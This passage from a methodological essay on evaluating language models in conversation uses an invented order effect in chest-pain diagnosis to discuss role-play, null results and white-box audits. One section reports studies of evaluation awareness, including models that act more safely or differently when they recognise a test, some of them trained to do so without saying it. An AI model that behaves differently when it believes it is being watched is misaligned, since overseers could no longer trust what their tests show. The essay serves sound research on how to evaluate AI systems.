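In the other, the position of the test has no direct effect, but the model sometimes sticks to its own early guess. Say it suggests a heart attack early on in 80% of early-test runs and 60% of late-test runs. In 40% of runs it repeats this first suggestion, and in the rest it considers all the facts and names a heart attack half the time. The rates are then

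early test: 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.62

late test: 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.54

More runs of the same experiment cannot separate these explanations. A different experiment might, for example one that scripts the model's earlier replies as "Noted" so that it has no written guess to repeat. If the gap disappears, the researcher can reject position alone as the explanation. If the gap stays at 8 points, repetition of written guesses can't be the cause. But the model might still form an early judgement without writing it down, and that would look the same as extra weight.

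Behavioural experiments can rule out mechanisms one at a time, but others that nobody has thought of may explain the results as well as the one that remains. Kang applied this reasoning to the QQ equality, which both quantum projection and simple repetition satisfy, and described results only as compatible with a mechanism.

### A changed belief or a changed role

The 8-point change in answers is a change in belief if a belief is defined as what a model states or does, as Geng and colleagues define it. They also suggest that stated beliefs reflect internal representations, to explain the gap between statements and actions, but their experiments don't examine those representations.

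If a belief is more than a single answer, a change in belief should also affect answers to related questions. A model that has come to believe the man is having a heart attack should also recommend looking for a blocked artery, expect to find one, and write the same diagnosis in a neutral note to another doctor. On the role-play reading, the model is playing a character cued by the conversation, such as a doctor who has already told this patient it's his heart. The change should then shrink when someone ends the role-play. If the order effect were 8 points when the patient asks and 1 point when the model writes the note in a branch of the conversation, that would fit role-play better than belief.

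In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these readings using the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. They found a direction in that state that separated true from false answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Then they gave the model conversations that other models had taken part in or written. In one, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

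After that conversation, accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%, but accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%. The internal readings for the chakra questions also flipped, so that false answers looked true. Changes in both the answers and the internal state might suggest belief, but they may not settle the matter.

In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped depending on which side the model was playing. Stories that were clearly science fiction changed the readings much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues therefore favour role-play as the explanation. Even if the readings do reflect a belief, it is very unlike a human one, because it reverses with every turn of the debate.

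These few conversations were rather extreme, and they don't show that a model is playing a role when it gives a slightly different diagnosis. The effect was also weaker in a 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4B one. The researcher can't choose between the two readings of the invented result until they test related questions and other roles. Under either reading, the change lasts only as long as the text that caused it stays in the conversation history.

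### Rust's claim about where understanding lies

Some people reject the question of what the model believes or understands. In *When Dialogue Becomes Dangerous*, John Rust argues that the participants in a long dialogue enact understanding together, and that neither possesses it. On this view, asking whether the system really understands begins to look like a "category error".

Rust's main example is a meeting between a doctoral student and a supervisor, who has three things to discuss: a promising idea, a weakness in the method and a possible extension. If the supervisor opens with the weakness, the idea seems to need rescuing and the extension seems premature. If the idea comes first, the weakness looks solvable and the extension natural. Rust holds that nobody has learned anything new in either version, yet the order changes which next steps make sense. He concludes that prediction alone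 can't adequately describe sustained dialogue with a model.

Rust's method of varying the dialogue and comparing the results doesn't depend on this claim. It doesn't support the claim either, because the 8-point effect would look the same whether understanding was in the model, in the interaction or nowhere.

The supervision example also has a more ordinary explanation. Sher and McKenzie's point about information leakage applies to order as well as wording. A supervisor who opens with a flaw probably considers it serious, so the student who becomes cautious has learned something from the order. Order effects are also consistent with next-word prediction, because a system that predicts from all the earlier words can easily make different predictions when their order changes.

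Replay is harder to reconcile with Rust's view. When a researcher sends a model a finished script, there is no live interaction, yet order can still change the reply. The internal changes Lampinen and colleagues found appeared in conversations the model had not taken part in. If two models reply differently to the same history, the difference must come from the models or their settings. So at least part of what makes a reply depend on order is inside the system, and it is reasonable to ask what that part is.

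Rust could answer that replay leaves out the user, who adapts to the model as the model adapts to the user. He is right that neither alone determines where a conversation goes, which is a good reason to study users too. But we can still assess the model's part in it, as we can assess how well each player plays in a game of chess.

### What a null result needs

Another team could repeat the chest pain experiment with only 40 cases, find the same 8-point difference as the first researcher but with an interval that includes zero, and report the opposite conclusion, that the model isn't sensitive to order.

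To show that order has no average effect large enough to matter, the whole interval for that effect has to lie within limits chosen in advance, as when testing whether an answer has returned after reframing. If a 5-point change in the rate of heart attack diagnoses is the smallest that would matter to a clinic, the limits are −5 and 5. If order truly has no average effect and cases vary as much as they do here, the team needs about 380 cases for an 80% chance of getting an interval within those limits. Large effects in opposite directions could still be cancelling out, so the team should also compare the disagreement between orders with the noise floor.

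A null result may also hold only for the settings tested. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to other questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until more than three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, both the answers and readings of the model's internal state got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did, though Kaplan is less certain of that figure.

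He changed the model through training rather than conversation, but an order effect could also go undetected in a test with reasoning on and then appear when a company turns reasoning off to save money.

### When a model recognises a test

The invented cases have tidy facts and a closed question with a list of diagnoses, so the model may recognise them as a test. If it then behaves differently than it would with a patient, all six conclusions could be wrong for ordinary use.

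Some models mention that they may be in a test. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 10% to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% in earlier models. Finding out whether this recognition changes what models do is harder. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared replies that showed awareness of a test with replies that didn't. Three models carried out the requested action in 14.5% to 30.4% of the aware replies and 38.8% to 46.1% of the others. But the aware group also contained more hypothetical scenarios, which might explain part of the gap.

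Directly changing the model's awareness of being tested avoids this problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal state to suppress mentions of testing. This made the model more likely to take harmful actions in some staged scenarios, but the alteration may have affected more than its recognition of tests.

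Other results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises two of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added statements about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. The kind of test described in the reasoning may also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities rather than a test of its limits.

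The absence of such statements is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to their code more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, the difference between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0 points in one model and 65.3 points in a smaller one. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that silent recognition is possible but does not show that it is common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites evidence that models which have learned about safety tests during training may act more safely without mentioning one.

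Models that appear to recognise a test may sometimes be responding only to the prompt's layout. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied the format of prompts separately from their context, Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC for telling tests from ordinary use fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

If a model recognises that it is being tested and becomes equally cautious in both orders, the two rates change but the gap between them may not. The comparison is more likely to be distorted if one order looks more like a test than the other, or if caution makes the model wait for all the facts. The order effect could then be, for example, 8 points in the test and 20 in real use. To check for this, the researcher can rewrite some cases as untidy messages from patients, have people rate how test-like each version looks, and see whether the effect varies with the ratings.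 Kaplan made a similar check and found that his most test-like questions showed no less change than the others, though he doesn't rule out that recognition affected his results.

### What internal access adds, and where it falls short

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a system's inputs and outputs (black-box access). There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors choose the ones that seem relevant and can miss unusual failures. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the tested answers without correcting the underlying fault. The paper recommends letting auditors examine and retrain the model (white-box access) and read documentation about its data and development (outside-the-box access). Access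 to token probabilities is a form of grey-box access, between black-box and white-box.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. It works with any kind of model, carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access, and tests the system itself rather than a description of it. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not sufficient. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but they may not if the model recognises tests or if the product adds memory and hidden instructions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites test recognition as one reason tests for deception need internal access.

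How much access researchers need to a model depends on what they want to conclude. They can find out whether order changes its diagnoses by presenting the same information in different orders and comparing the replies, but this kind of testing can't certify that the model will never do something dangerous in any conversation. Internal access helps most with questions about mechanism, because researchers can change part of the model's internal state and see what happens to the reply.

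Looking inside the model doesn't always give a clear answer. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced single earlier replies by Qwen3-14B with "Acknowledged" and measured how much each edit changed the model's internal state at later user messages. Overall, edits that improved the final score seemed to change it slightly less than edits that made no difference, but the two groups contained different mixes of tasks. When each task counted equally, or when the comparison was within the same conversation, helpful edits changed it slightly more. This isn't very surprising, since an edit can alter the reply only by altering something inside the model.

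The researchers also looked for a more specific sign of influence and found a different one in each task. Edits that helped with software commands shifted the model's attention to its earlier replies, but edits that helped with programming or table captions did not detectably do this. The total change in internal state at later messages distinguished helpful edits only in programming. For table captions, the researchers restored the original internal state to see whether the improvement disappeared. The results in two sets of conversations were loosely similar, but the intervals for the second set included zero. A researcher who had studied only one task might have mistaken the sign found there for a general mechanism.

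*The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides a clearer internal measure of a model's character. It identified a direction in the internal states of three open-weight models that runs from assistant-like roles, such as consultant, to roles such as ghost or hermit. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, and moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. Pushing the internal state back toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful replies to prompts that assigned them a dangerous role, a kind of causal evidence that purely behavioural experiments cannot provide.

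The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the models' position, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. Apparent gradual drift may therefore be mostly a reaction to what the user has just written, although users' messages also change as a conversation goes on. Sending a coding question at turn 15 of an emotional conversation would help to distinguish drift from a reaction to the latest message. The models' position also correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52), explaining roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

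Models with similar internal structure can even behave in opposite ways. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tested four models and found that, in all of them, the internal direction for detecting that something was made up was almost unrelated to the direction for refusing to answer. Gemma detected invented names perfectly but usually made up facts about them, while Llama refused to answer. An auditor could not have predicted from these directions alone which model would refuse.

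Internal measures can also change their meaning partway through a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing a model's internal state along one fixed direction sometimes had opposite effects on its answers at earlier and later points in the same conversation. A measure calibrated on single questions may therefore be wrong by turn 20, so researchers have to check it at that point against answers they know to be true or false.
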